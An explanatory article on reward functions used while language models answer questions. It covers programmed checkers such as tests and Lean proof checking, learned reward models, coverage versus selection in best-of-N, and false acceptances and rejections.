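# Reward functions at inference time: programmed checks or learned models, binary or continuous scores, complete or partial reasoning

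## What a reward function does while a model is answering

A reward function assigns a number to text written by a language model. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries things, receives a numerical reward and changes its behaviour to increase it. Developers use these rewards to train language models before release, and also later, while a model is answering a question. At that stage, they can use the number to pick one answer out of several, show the model that an attempt failed, or adjust the model itself to one hard problem.

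### Sampling, traces and prefixes

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and this process, called sampling, repeats. Because the draws are random, asking the same question twice usually produces two different texts, and one may be right and the other wrong.

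A trace is everything the model writes in one attempt at a problem, including its reasoning and final answer. Traces can be very long. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, gave competition mathematics problems to the open model gpt-oss-20b at its highest effort setting, and 16% of its 14,880 traces reached the 81,920-token limit. A prefix is the beginning of a trace, up to some point before its end. All the traces a model could write for one question form a tree, with the question at the root, a prefix at each fork and a complete trace at the end of each branch.

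A step is usually one coherent piece of reasoning, such as a deduction or an intermediate result, that is longer than a token and shorter than the full trace. But Ke, Jiao and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* that some methods count a single token as a step and others the entire response, so "a reward for each step" can mean anything from one number per trace to thousands.

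Traditionally, training uses many problems to change a model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its probabilities. Inference then keeps the weights fixed and uses any extra computing power to search for a better answer to a new question. Some newer methods instead update the weights on the question they are trying to answer. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, therefore separate test-time learning, which changes the state of the model, from test-time scaling, which uses more computation and typically leaves no lasting change. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey that found 87 papers on such updating, describes the divide between training and inference as dissolving into a continuum. Inference in this wider sense is everything that happens after the question arrives, including weight updates.

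### The reward as a function

A reward function is a map r = R(x, y), where x is the problem, y is a trace or a prefix of one, and r is a number. For the problem 17 × 24, a simple R returns 1 if the last number in the trace is 408 and 0 otherwise. R is a checker if people programmed it, as here, and a learned reward model if it is a neural network trained or prompted to produce the score.

The simple R above requires knowing the correct answer in advance, which is a serious limitation in practice. Training problems normally come with answer keys, but questions at inference usually don't. Hariri and colleagues measured two learned scorers on the same 104,160 mathematics responses. The scorer that saw the reference answer rated a random correct response above a random wrong one 98% of the time. The scorer that worked without it did so 87% of the time, and only this result is relevant to new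 questions that have no answer key. The two scorers are different models, so the missing reference may not explain the whole gap.

The reward is a measurement that stands in for what people want, such as a correct answer or a fast program, and it can be wrong.

### Three roles

A reward function used as a verifier accepts, rejects or ranks candidate answers. In best-of-N with N = 8, for example, a model writes eight solutions to a contest problem, a learned reward model scores each one, and the system submits the highest-scoring solution.

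When a reward is used as feedback, it goes back to the model and guides its next attempt, while the model's weights stay fixed. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) show a typical case from programming in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. A test run ends in a division by zero, and the model receives the type of error, the line number (73) and the input that caused the crash. It then writes a corrected program. The reward alone would be a zero, and the text from the same test is often what makes that score useful.

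Training uses the reward to update the model's weights. Suppose a model tries a puzzle 64 times and three attempts pass the check. An update makes the tokens in those three attempts somewhat more probable, so when the model tries another 64 times, more attempts should pass.

The same reward can serve in all three roles. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in writing fast GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips. The reward is one divided by the kernel's running time, or zero if the kernel fails a validity check. The researchers used it as a verifier when they sampled 25,600 independent attempts and kept the best one. They used it as a feedback signal in a search program that stores earlier attempts with their rewards and builds new prompts from them. They used it as a teacher in their own method, which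 makes 50 rounds of 512 attempts, also 25,600 in total, and updates the model's weights after each round. Their method also starts new attempts from good earlier solutions, so it uses the reward as both a teacher and a feedback signal.

A reward needs different properties in each role. For best-of-N, all that matters is which candidate it ranks first. A feedback signal has to contain something the model can act on. A reward used as a teacher has to give different scores to the traces the model actually writes. Hübotter and colleagues note that in a standard training method, learning stalls when every attempt in a group gets the same reward, which on hard problems is often zero.

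### Two words with several meanings

Much of the literature uses "verifier" for any scorer, regardless of its type or purpose. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, applies the word to unit tests, majority votes, language models acting as judges, and reward models. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, note that reward models are often called verifier models. The "verifiers" in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) range from exact string matching to a judge model that replies YES or NO, and they compute both training rewards and test scores. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, instead distinguish a judge, which forms an overall opinion, from a verifier, which confirms correctness in more detail. Because the term is used so broadly, readers should check whether a program or a network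 does the scoring.

"Teacher" has no settled meaning. In older work on distillation, it is a stronger model whose outputs a weaker one imitates. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), Razin, Wang and colleagues use it for a reward model that guides training, and they prove that even a perfectly accurate one can teach very slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the texts the model in training is likely to write. The "self-teacher" of Hübotter and colleagues is the model itself, rereading its attempt after seeing the feedback. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), by Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, the teaching comes from the model's own pooled attempts. In all these uses, the teaching changes a model's weights, and that is the sense that matters for choosing a reward.

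### Three design questions

Choosing a reward involves three decisions: whether it is a program or a learned model, whether its scores are binary (two values, such as pass and fail) or continuous (on a fine scale), and whether it needs a complete trace or can score a prefix. The table shows that these choices vary independently, so programmed rewards are not always binary and learned rewards are not always continuous.

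| Reward | Programmed or learned | Binary or continuous | Complete or partial | What the number means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | Programmed | Binary | Complete | The final answer equals a given answer |
| Measured running time | Programmed | Continuous | Complete | How fast the finished program runs |
| Estimated probability of correctness | Learned | Continuous | Complete | How likely the trace is to be right, by the network's estimate |
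| Yes/no judge | Learned | Binary | Complete | A judge model's verdict on the answer |
| Constraint check on a prefix | Programmed | Binary | Partial | The text so far can still become valid |
| Process reward model | Learned | Continuous | Partial | The quality of a step, given the steps before it |

The table leaves out two possible combinations. A judge model that labels the latest step right or wrong gives a learned, binary score for partial reasoning. To get a programmed, continuous score for partial reasoning, a system can have the model complete the reasoning ten times, run a checker on the ten results and use the share that pass.

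Answer matching needs a reference answer, which is a problem when there is no answer key. Jayalath and colleagues have the model write many attempts, then merge them into one estimated answer. An attempt earns 1 if its final answer agrees with the estimate and 0 if it does not. The check is still a program, but its scores are only as reliable as the estimate.

Discrete judgments can easily be turned into continuous scores. For questions such as health advice, where no single answer is right, Jayalath and colleagues have a judge model answer a list of yes/no questions about a response and use the fraction of yeses as the reward, so four out of five gives 0.8. Kwok and colleagues ask a judge for a grade on a 20-point scale, then average all the grades, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the most probable one, as is usual. If the judge puts 60% on grade 12 and 40% on grade 13,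 the reward is 12.4 rather than 12.

Checking a partial program takes more work than checking a complete one. An ordinary compiler, the tool that turns program text into something a computer can run, expects a whole program, and *Generative Compilation* (2026) explains that existing compilers cannot directly check a prefix. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) describes a checker that tests, after each new token, whether the program so far could still grow into one whose data types fit together. If not, the software discards the token and samples another. Passing this check means much less than passing a test suite, because it shows only that the program can still become valid, not that it will do what the user asked.

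### Coverage and selection

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability 0.3 on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Eight attempts all fail with probability 0.7^8, or about 0.06, so the probability that at least one is correct, called the coverage, is about 0.94. Coverage is 0.51 with two attempts, 0.76 with four and 0.997 with sixteen.

That looks like an easy way to turn a weak model into a strong one, but the user gets one answer and not eight. On average 2.4 of the eight attempts are correct and 5.6 are wrong. A system that submits one of them at random is right with probability 0.3, exactly as if it had made a single attempt, and the other seven were wasted. Iyengar writes the success of such a system as a product:

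P(success) = P(a correct candidate exists) × P(the system selects it, given that it exists)

With eight attempts the first factor is 0.94. Random choice makes the second factor 0.32, which gives back the 0.3. A reward that finds a correct candidate two times out of three, when there is one, lifts success to 0.63. From there, doubling the number of attempts to sixteen would add less than four percentage points, even if the extra wrong answers did not make the choice any harder. Raising the second factor to 0.8 would add more than twelve. (How the second factor depends on a reward's error rates is a matter for the success formulas, which come with the choice between binary and continuous scores.)

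If a checker recognises correct answers without error, as a proof checker does for a formal proof of the right statement, the system can submit any answer that passes. Its success rate then equals its coverage, the share of problems for which it generates at least one correct answer. If the checker makes errors, the success rate is lower than the coverage.

The figure of 0.94 applies to a single problem with a solve rate of 0.3, not to a collection of problems with that average. If half the problems have a solve rate of 0.6 and the model never solves the other half, the average is still 0.3, but coverage at eight attempts is only 0.50. Real collections are more like this uneven one. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, solves problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally difficult, coverage at ten attempts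 would be 96%. The measured rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Coverage rises with enough attempts, and selecting a correct one then becomes the bottleneck. Iyengar finds that coverage on the same benchmark reaches 98%, while majority voting, which submits the most common final answer, stays near 43%. Stronger models and better selectors narrow the gap but don't close it. On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks for agents, Kwok and colleagues calculate that a perfect selector would reach 98.9% by choosing from the attempts of every system on the leaderboard. Their own system reaches 86.5%, though it may have had a narrower pool of attempts to choose from.

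With a poor reward, extra attempts can lower accuracy. Hariri and colleagues sampled 80 answers per question from a model that was right 75.6% of the time on a single attempt. Coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct answer, rose to 91.7%. But accuracy fell to 65.8% when they selected the answer whose tokens had the highest average log-probability, a rough measure of the model's confidence.

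## Programmed checks: tests, proof checkers and measurements

A model's confidence is only weakly related to whether its answer is correct. A checker tests the answer itself by running the program, checking each line of a proof, or comparing the result with a known one. How reliably a pass indicates a correct answer depends on the information available to the checker and how much of the task its test covers.

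### What each checker needs and what a pass certifies

| Checker | What it needs besides the model's answer | What a pass certifies |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | The correct answer | The final answer equals the correct one |
| Unit tests | Inputs paired with expected outputs | The program gives those outputs on those inputs |
| Property tests | A rule for all outputs, and many inputs | No input tried so far broke the rule |
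| Constraint check | The rules of the task in a form a program can test | The answer obeys the rules someone wrote down |
| Proof checker | A formal statement | The statement follows from the axioms |
| Simulator | A computer model of the surroundings, and a goal | The plan reaches the goal in the simulated world |
| Measurement | A fixed workload and an instrument, such as a clock | None; it returns a quantity for that workload on that machine |

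Answer matching checks only the final answer, so a pass doesn't show that the reasoning is sound. This matters little on easy problems. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, read 105 traces in which a small Llama model had reached the listed answer to a grade-school word problem, and judged the reasoning sound in over 90% of them. Correct answers can be a less reliable sign of a sound solution when the model has to write working code. Liu and Xie (2026), in *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems by writing Python functions. Its final answer was right on 67.5% of 400 evaluation problems, but only 52.25% of its solutions also met every other requirement, such as the prescribed format and hidden tests of each function, so more than a fifth of the solutions with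 right answers failed at least one other requirement.

Liu and Xie also constructed an example in which different checks disagree. The problem asks how likely it is that n^n + 50 and n + 1 have no common factor, for a random whole number n in a very long range. Because n^n leaves the same remainder as (−1)^n on division by n + 1, the answer depends on whether n + 1 shares a factor with 51 (when n is even) or with 49 (when n is odd). One solution treats the two cases separately and gets 265/357. The other wrongly uses 49 in both cases and gets 6/7. Both programs run without an error and print the answers their solutions report, so neither of those checks can tell them apart. A unit test at n = 2 exposes the mistake, because 54 and 3 share the factor 3 but the faulty program finds no common factor. Comparing 6/7 with the answer key would also catch the mistake, but the unit test needs no key,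 since anyone can work out the small case directly.

Property tests check whether a program's output follows a general rule. For a sorting program, the rule might be that the output is in ascending order and contains exactly the items of the input. A computer can check this on thousands of random lists without anyone supplying the sorted versions.

Constraint checks range from complete to superficial. The rules of sudoku define what a solution is, so a grid that obeys them all is correct. If a summary is limited to 200 words, a program can check its length, but that check doesn't measure whether the summary is faithful. Passing a test in a simulator shows only that an answer works in the simulated world. A robot's route that works in a virtual warehouse may fail in the real one if the simulation leaves out wet floors.

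A measurement such as running time varies from run to run and from machine to machine, and it needs a correctness test beside it, because a program that returns at once without doing the work is very fast. (Searching for better programs with such scores is a matter for the section on feedback.)

### The missing answer key

Answer matching is the simplest check, but it is little use on new questions, which have no answer key. At inference, programmed checks are therefore used for tasks where a program can test an answer in some other way. For example, finding the factors of 8,051 takes some work, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. Sudoku grids and formal proofs are also easier to check than to produce. Many questions lack this property. If a problem asks how many ways eight guests can sit at a table under certain rules, a program can usually check the count only by counting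 again.

Code lies in between, and it's easy to overestimate how much of it can be checked. Brown and colleagues class three of their five benchmarks as having automatic verifiers: CodeContests (competitive programming problems with test cases), SWE-bench Lite (real GitHub issues with each project's test suite) and MiniF2F-MATH (formally stated mathematics problems). The other two, GSM8K and MATH, contain word problems and have only an answer key. But the CodeContests test cases are hidden from the model, and they are a kind of answer key too, because whoever wrote them had to know what the right program does. A developer with a new bug often has no test that a correct repair would pass, and Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) note in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that human-written tests are rarely available in deployment.

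There are partial ways around this. Programming problems often come with a few public examples, and Iyengar used those as the checker for CodeContests, then used the full set of tests to determine whether solutions were actually correct. A model can also write its own tests, though these can be wrong and often give several candidates the same score. Brown and colleagues suggest translating informal mathematics problems into a formal language so that a proof checker can verify the proofs, though the translation may be wrong.

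### Wrong programs that pass and right answers that fail

A false acceptance is a wrong candidate that passes the check. Stroebl and colleagues found one in HumanEval, a collection of short Python tasks. The task was to return only the positive numbers from a list. One model's program also converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the standard tests contained only whole numbers. Other programs passed because no test included an empty list, or because the test inputs were too small to reveal how slow they were.

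A false rejection occurs when a check rejects a correct candidate. In a typical example from *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025), the answer key has "120 minutes", the model writes "2 hours", and a program that compares the text rejects it. A rule that converts all times to minutes can fix this case, but according to the survey, comprehensive rules take a long time to write.

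Test suites also reject correct work. Brown and colleagues ran the CodeContests tests on solutions that the dataset lists as correct, and at least one solution failed for 35 of the 122 problems with Python solutions. Some problems allow several correct outputs, but the tests accept only one. In others, a program had generated test inputs by altering existing ones, and the altered inputs broke the problem's rules, such as a zero where the description specifies a positive number. They also found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had flaky tests, which can pass or fail the same code on different runs. Two of these problems involved Python sets, which have no fixed order, so a fix that didn't sort the items passed only when they happened to be in the expected order.

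When a system samples until something passes, a false rejection makes it try again and lose some computing time, while a false acceptance makes it stop and submit a wrong answer. Stroebl and colleagues therefore regard false rejections as the lesser problem. More sampling doesn't help, though, if a checker rejects every correct solution to a problem. They allow for this possibility but say it's unclear whether it happens in practice. Brown and colleagues had found a similar case in GSM8K. One problem had a wrong answer in its key, and it was the only problem in their sample on which Llama-3-70B-Instruct never matched the key in 10,000 attempts.

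### Two studies of repeated sampling from 2024

Brown and colleagues studied how far a model could get with repeated attempts at the same problem. They had two Llama-3 models write 10,000 independent solutions to each problem in GSM8K, MATH, CodeContests and MiniF2F-MATH, and had DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct make 250 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Lite.

Estimating coverage from such samples takes a little care. Suppose 3 of 10 attempts at a problem are correct. Putting the solve rate of 0.3 into the coverage formula gives 1 − 0.7^2 = 0.51 for two attempts, but this method comes out too low on average. Brown and colleagues used an unbiased estimate. With N attempts, of which c are correct, coverage at k attempts is

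1 − (N − c choose k) / (N choose k)

where "choose" counts the ways to pick k attempts. In the example there are 45 possible pairs, 21 of them contain only wrong attempts, and the estimate is 1 − 21/45, or 0.53. The benchmark's coverage is the average over its problems.

Coverage kept growing as the number of attempts increased by several orders of magnitude. On SWE-bench Lite it rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Gemma-2B, a very small model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests with 10,000 attempts. Sampling a weaker model several times could also be cheaper than sampling a stronger one once. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for about $11 in total, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. Repeated sampling only helps, though, if the model has some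 chance of solving the problem. The Pythia models, an older family, solved no CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts.

All of these figures are coverage, and they become success rates only if a checker finds the correct attempt. A checker does this for the formal proofs. The 56% on SWE-bench Lite is a success rate only if the benchmark's tests are available and correct. On MATH, coverage comes close to 100%, but the researchers had to select answers without the answer key. When they went from 100 to 10,000 attempts with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the largest gain from majority voting or a learned reward model was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

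Brown and colleagues could often fit the growth in coverage with the formula log(coverage) ≈ a·k^b, where a and b are constants fitted for each model and task. Iyengar later found that forecasts from such curves differ from the success rates achieved with real verifiers by 6 to 24 percentage points, because they assume a perfect verifier.

Stroebl and colleagues studied weak tests in a paper first circulated as *Inference Scaling fLaws*. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of simple Python tasks with extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, that have many more tests. They used the original tests as the checker and the extended tests to decide which programs were really correct. They drew at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+, from models of very different strength.

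Among the programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the extended tests more often. This limits what resampling can do. If a strong model is right on its first attempt more often than a weak model is right when its program passes, the weak model can't catch up with any number of attempts. Several models fell short of GPT-4o in this way. (The limit is the precision ceiling, and the success formulas for binary scores make it exact.)

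They then penalized mistakes. A correct submission scored 1, a wrong one lost some multiple of that, and submitting nothing scored 0. Computing time carried no penalty. If a wrong program loses 4 points, submitting is worthwhile only when p − 4(1 − p) is above zero, where p is the probability that the passing program is correct, so p has to be above 0.8. Early attempts mostly settle the easy tasks, which leaves later attempts for the hard ones, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. With this penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. With larger penalties, it could be zero.

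The result reflects weak tests more than sampling. Stroebl and colleagues report that a subset of tasks with poor tests accounts for most of the effect, and a checker that never accepts a wrong answer has no such limit. But in other settings too, the damage depends on the model as well as the tests.

Iyengar later reanalysed the HumanEval data and found that 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, wrong programs from stronger models passed more often. This trend seems opposite to the one Stroebl and colleagues found because the two rates have different denominators. Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that passed, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that were wrong.

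Made-up solve rates show how both can be true. Suppose the weak model gets 5 programs in 100 right. Of its 95 wrong programs, 1.5% pass, or about 1.4, so roughly 22% of the programs that pass are wrong. Suppose the strong model gets 90 right. Of its 10 wrong programs, 31% pass, or about 3, so only about 3% of the programs that pass are wrong. The strong model's passing programs are much more likely to be correct, even though the tests miss a much larger share of its mistakes, perhaps because those mistakes are subtler. Error rates measured with one model therefore don't transfer to the next, and anyone choosing a test suite as a reward needs to measure them again for each new model.

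### Lean and the statement it certifies

A proof checker comes closest to never accepting a wrong answer. Lean is a programming language that people, and now models, use to write mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, the program that checks proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms. It doesn't need a known proof for comparison, so it works just as well on unsolved problems.

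This lets people use arguments from a source that nobody trusts. In *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof*, Alexeev and Mixon (2025) had ChatGPT write thousands of lines of Lean to confirm a counterexample to a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. They weren't Lean experts, and they write that they couldn't have trusted the model's proof in any other form. Having to fill in every step also exposes gaps. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a proof that ChatGPT drafted and Aristotle, a proving system from the company Harmonic, turned into Lean. The human authors noticed only afterwards that a key construction in the draft didn't work, which puzzled them because the formal proof was complete. When they translated the formal proof back into ordinary mathematics, they found that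 Aristotle had replaced the construction with one that worked.

The largest case so far is Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995, in 129 pages. In September 2026 Anthropic released a complete Lean version, which dozens of agents running its model Claude had written in 11 days. It has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. People occasionally suggested priorities but, according to Anthropic, wrote no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

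To rely on the result, people need to check only the final statement and the axioms behind it, not all 13 million lines. If an agent misstated an intermediate theorem, Lean would still require a proof of it, so the worst outcome is a true theorem that doesn't help. Anthropic reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A program called a comparator also confirmed that the final statement matches the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics.

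These extra checks matter because the tick marks in Lean's editor can mislead. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that a theorem gets its marks even if it relies on another theorem whose proof is unfinished. Lean treats the gap as an axiom, so printing the axioms reveals it. The manual advises treating unreviewed AI proofs as cautiously as proofs by someone trying to cheat. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that a bug, since fixed by Lean's developers, let a false proof earn the marks, though the axiom list exposed it. The comparator, the strictest option, rebuilds the proof in isolation, replays it through the kernel and compares the theorem with a statement from a trusted file. According to the manual, even this assumes, among other things, that the kernel has no bugs and that the trusted statement contains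 no mistakes.

The last assumption is the hard one, because the kernel checks proofs of the formal statement but cannot check whether that statement matches what its author meant. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so Fermat's theorem stated for all natural numbers would be false, and a model could refute it in one line with 0^3 + 1^3 = 1^3. If the author accidentally added the condition a = b, the statement would be true but have a short proof. Lean would accept both the refutation and the proof, and neither would settle Fermat's question. Fermat's theorem is relatively easy to state correctly because it needs only whole numbers and powers. Many research problems depend on long chains of definitions, each of which can be slightly wrong.

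*Formal Conjectures* (2026) is a collection of 7,559 Lean statements led by researchers at Google DeepMind. Contributors have corrected 291 statements that didn't match the intended mathematics. Some were mistranslated into Lean, while others came from texts that were mistaken or left out conditions a human reader would assume. An audit of 100 statements from one test set, most of them solved problems or simple sanity checks, found at least 14 that were unfaithful. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were still at least as hard as the original. Four were impossible to prove, so every attempt at them would fail. Three were weaker than intended, and only these could lead to a false acceptance.

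Open problems carry more risk, because no accepted proof exists to show that the statement is sound. Aristotle produced a Lean proof for Erdős problem 728 in January 2026, but the problem was vaguely worded, and *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that it was at first unclear whether the proof addressed the version Erdős had in mind. Mathematicians later accepted the problem as solved. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* check by hand that every result on an open conjecture settles the intended question, even after the kernel has accepted the proof.

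## Learned reward models: how a network comes to score an answer

Most questions people ask a language model come with neither a formal statement for a proof checker nor tests to run. A learned reward model is instead trained on earlier answers labeled right or wrong. With enough of these examples, the network can score answers to new questions that have no answer key. Its score is only an estimate, and nobody can read the rule behind it as they could read a program.

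### From right and wrong labels to a probability

An outcome reward model is a learned reward model that scores a complete trace. To build one, developers start from problems whose answers they know. A language model writes many solutions to each problem, and answer matching labels each one 1 (right) or 0 (wrong). Only this stage requires the answer key. A second network then takes a problem and a solution and returns a number r between 0 and 1. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all the labelled solutions:

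L = −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

Here y is the label and log is the natural logarithm. If the network returns 0.9, the loss is 0.11 when the solution is right and 2.30 when it is wrong, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

The network learns from binary labels but outputs a continuous score. Suppose it can't distinguish between ten solutions, seven of which are right. It has to give all ten the same score r, and their average loss, −[0.7 log r + 0.3 log(1 − r)], is lowest at r = 0.7. The score therefore estimates the fraction of solutions that are right among those that look alike to the network.

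That estimate depends on the mix of solutions in the training data. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), for example, used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. If half of all solutions are right, a score of 0.8 from such a network means odds of four to one that the solution is right. If the model in use is right only 20% of the time, the same evidence gives a probability of only 0.5. Correcting for this doesn't change the order of the candidates, so best-of-N is unaffected, but without the correction a rule such as "accept anything above 0.75" would accept too many wrong solutions.

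### The 2021 experiment on word problems

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced the GSM8K benchmark and the recipe above. They trained a GPT-3 model on the benchmark's 7,500 training problems, stopping after two passes through the data because further passes made its solutions too similar. They then used this model to generate 100 solutions to each problem and trained a separate copy to score them. The labels were somewhat noisy because answer matching ignores the reasoning.

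Their scoring part consisted of just two numbers, which shift and scale the network's output for one special token to produce the score. They used squared error, (r − y)², as the loss and found that cross-entropy made a negligible difference. Both losses are lowest at the same score, which is 0.7 in the example above.

When one 6-billion-parameter model generated 100 answers at test time and another selected the one it scored highest, the pair slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Cobbe and colleagues equate this gain to making the model 30 times larger. The scorer did not help when it was trained on few problems, probably because it memorised the right answers before it learned to recognise sound reasoning.

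Pairing a large solution-writing model with a small scorer worked much better than pairing a small one with a large scorer. Cobbe and colleagues inferred that the scorer may rely on fairly coarse cues. Accuracy also began to fall beyond 400 solutions per problem, an early case of over-optimisation. Taking a vote among the three to five highest-scoring solutions out of 100 worked better than using only the top one.

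### Four forms of learned reward

Cobbe and colleagues add a scalar head, a small component that outputs a number, to a language model. Scoring each candidate takes one pass through the network and generates no text.

A language model can also produce a score without any added components. Zhang and colleagues show it the problem and the solution, ask whether the answer is correct, and use the probability of the token "Yes" as the reward. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) divides this probability by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", so 0.6 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No" gives 0.75. Training uses the same objective as ordinary text prediction, with the correct verdict as the next token. Zhang and colleagues found that using the probability of "Yes" alone worked about as well as a scalar head, or slightly better.

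A reasoning judge writes out a check of the solution before giving its verdict, so the probability of "Yes" depends on the result of that check. Different samples of the check can lead to different verdicts, and Zhang and colleagues therefore average the probability over 32 of them.

Pairwise methods learn from comparisons. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, collected ten solutions to each problem and trained a scalar head on every pair of a right solution i and a wrong solution j. The loss for a pair is

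L = −log σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns a difference in scores into the probability that i ranks above j, so a lead of 2 means 0.88. Adding 5 to every score would leave this loss unchanged. The scores rank candidates, but they don't give the probability that any of them is right. (A small extra penalty in the full loss keeps them near zero.)

Once trained, this network still scores one candidate at a time. Other pairwise models read two answers together and pick the better one. If every answer has to be compared with every other, the computation grows quickly, from 28 comparisons for eight candidates to 2,016 for 64.

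| Form | Cost | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head | One pass per candidate | Cheap enough for hundreds of candidates | Needs much training data and gives no reasons |
| Probability of "Yes" | One pass per candidate | Needs no added part and works even without special training | Little or no more accurate than a scalar head |
| Reasoning judge | One or more written checks per candidate | Finds subtler errors and explains its verdict | A check can cost as much as the solution |
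| Side-by-side comparison | One judgment per pair | Needs no absolute scale | Picks a winner even when both answers are wrong |

### What reasoning adds to a judge

To train a reasoning judge, developers need examples of good checks, which answer keys don't contain. Zhang and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro write checks of grade-school math solutions and kept those that reached the right verdict. This filter is weak by itself because a guessed verdict is right half the time, so they also showed Gemini a reference solution while it wrote the checks. They then trained smaller models from Google's Gemma family on these checks to judge solutions without a reference.

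In one example, Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. The solution misses the word "each" and calculates $8 for the pair instead of $16. The scalar head scored this solution 0.999, while the reasoning judge detected the error and gave it an average score of 0.0015.

Zhang and colleagues report that best-of-N with the judge raised accuracy on GSM8K to 93.4%, from 73% for a single answer with no selection. A scalar head choosing from the same solutions reached about 91%, according to Liu and colleagues, who read the value off a chart. On harder competition problems from MATH, accuracy was 28% for a single answer, about 39% with the scalar head and 44.6% with the judge. Most of the improvement therefore came from using any trained scorer, and the written reasoning added two to six points.

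Special training mattered in 2024, when Gemini 1.0 Pro, a stronger model that hadn't been trained to judge, did worse than the small Gemma judges. Models have since become much better at reasoning, and their judging has improved with it. Liu and colleagues prompted ten models to judge mathematics solutions. OpenAI's o3, the best solver among them, was right 86.9% of the time, compared with 60.0% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But better solvers weren't always better judges. GPT-4o solved few of the hard problems yet judged better than several much stronger solvers.

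Developers can also train a judge by reinforcement learning, without examples of good checks. In *AgentV-RL* (2026), the judge receives a reward of 1 when its verdict matches the label and −1 when it doesn't, and learns from whichever of its own checks led to the right verdict.

### Paying for better verdicts

Lee and colleagues compared scalar heads and reasoning judges using the same underlying networks and data, on multiple-choice questions from 14 fields including law, health and engineering. Their reasoning judge for complete traces gave the most consistent gains, but it was more than 100 times slower than the scalar head, taking 0.0571 seconds per trace compared with 0.0005.

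A user could spend that computing time on more attempts instead. Montgomery and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model write 32 solutions to each problem from AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition. Scoring the solutions with a small scalar head added 2% to the computation. Having Heimdall, a reasoning judge, check each solution once took over 50% more computation than writing them.

Best-of-32, which submits the solution the scorer rates highest out of 32, reached 60.8%, while a simple majority vote reached 66.6%, because with many candidates a single wrong solution with a very high score is enough to win. A weighted vote, which adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer, did better at 68.8%. If three solutions end in 12 with scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and one ends in 15 with 0.9, best-of-N submits 15, but the weighted vote submits 12 because its total is 1.4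 against 0.9. A variant that penalises answers with little support reached 69.1%.

At equal total computation, these combinations outperformed the reasoning judge up to a budget slightly above the computation needed to write 32 solutions. Beyond that, further attempts added little coverage and the judge performed better. A judge is therefore a better use of computation once the candidates already include a right answer and the difficulty is finding it.

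### Scoring the candidates together

All these methods except side-by-side comparison score each candidate separately, and a vote uses only the final answers. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network that scores the candidates together and uses more than their final answers. It takes the language model's internal representations of the answers in all N traces and estimates the probability that each answer is right. Some of its connections link every answer to every other, some link only equivalent answers, and some stay within one trace. The same trace can therefore receive different scores depending on the other traces in its group.

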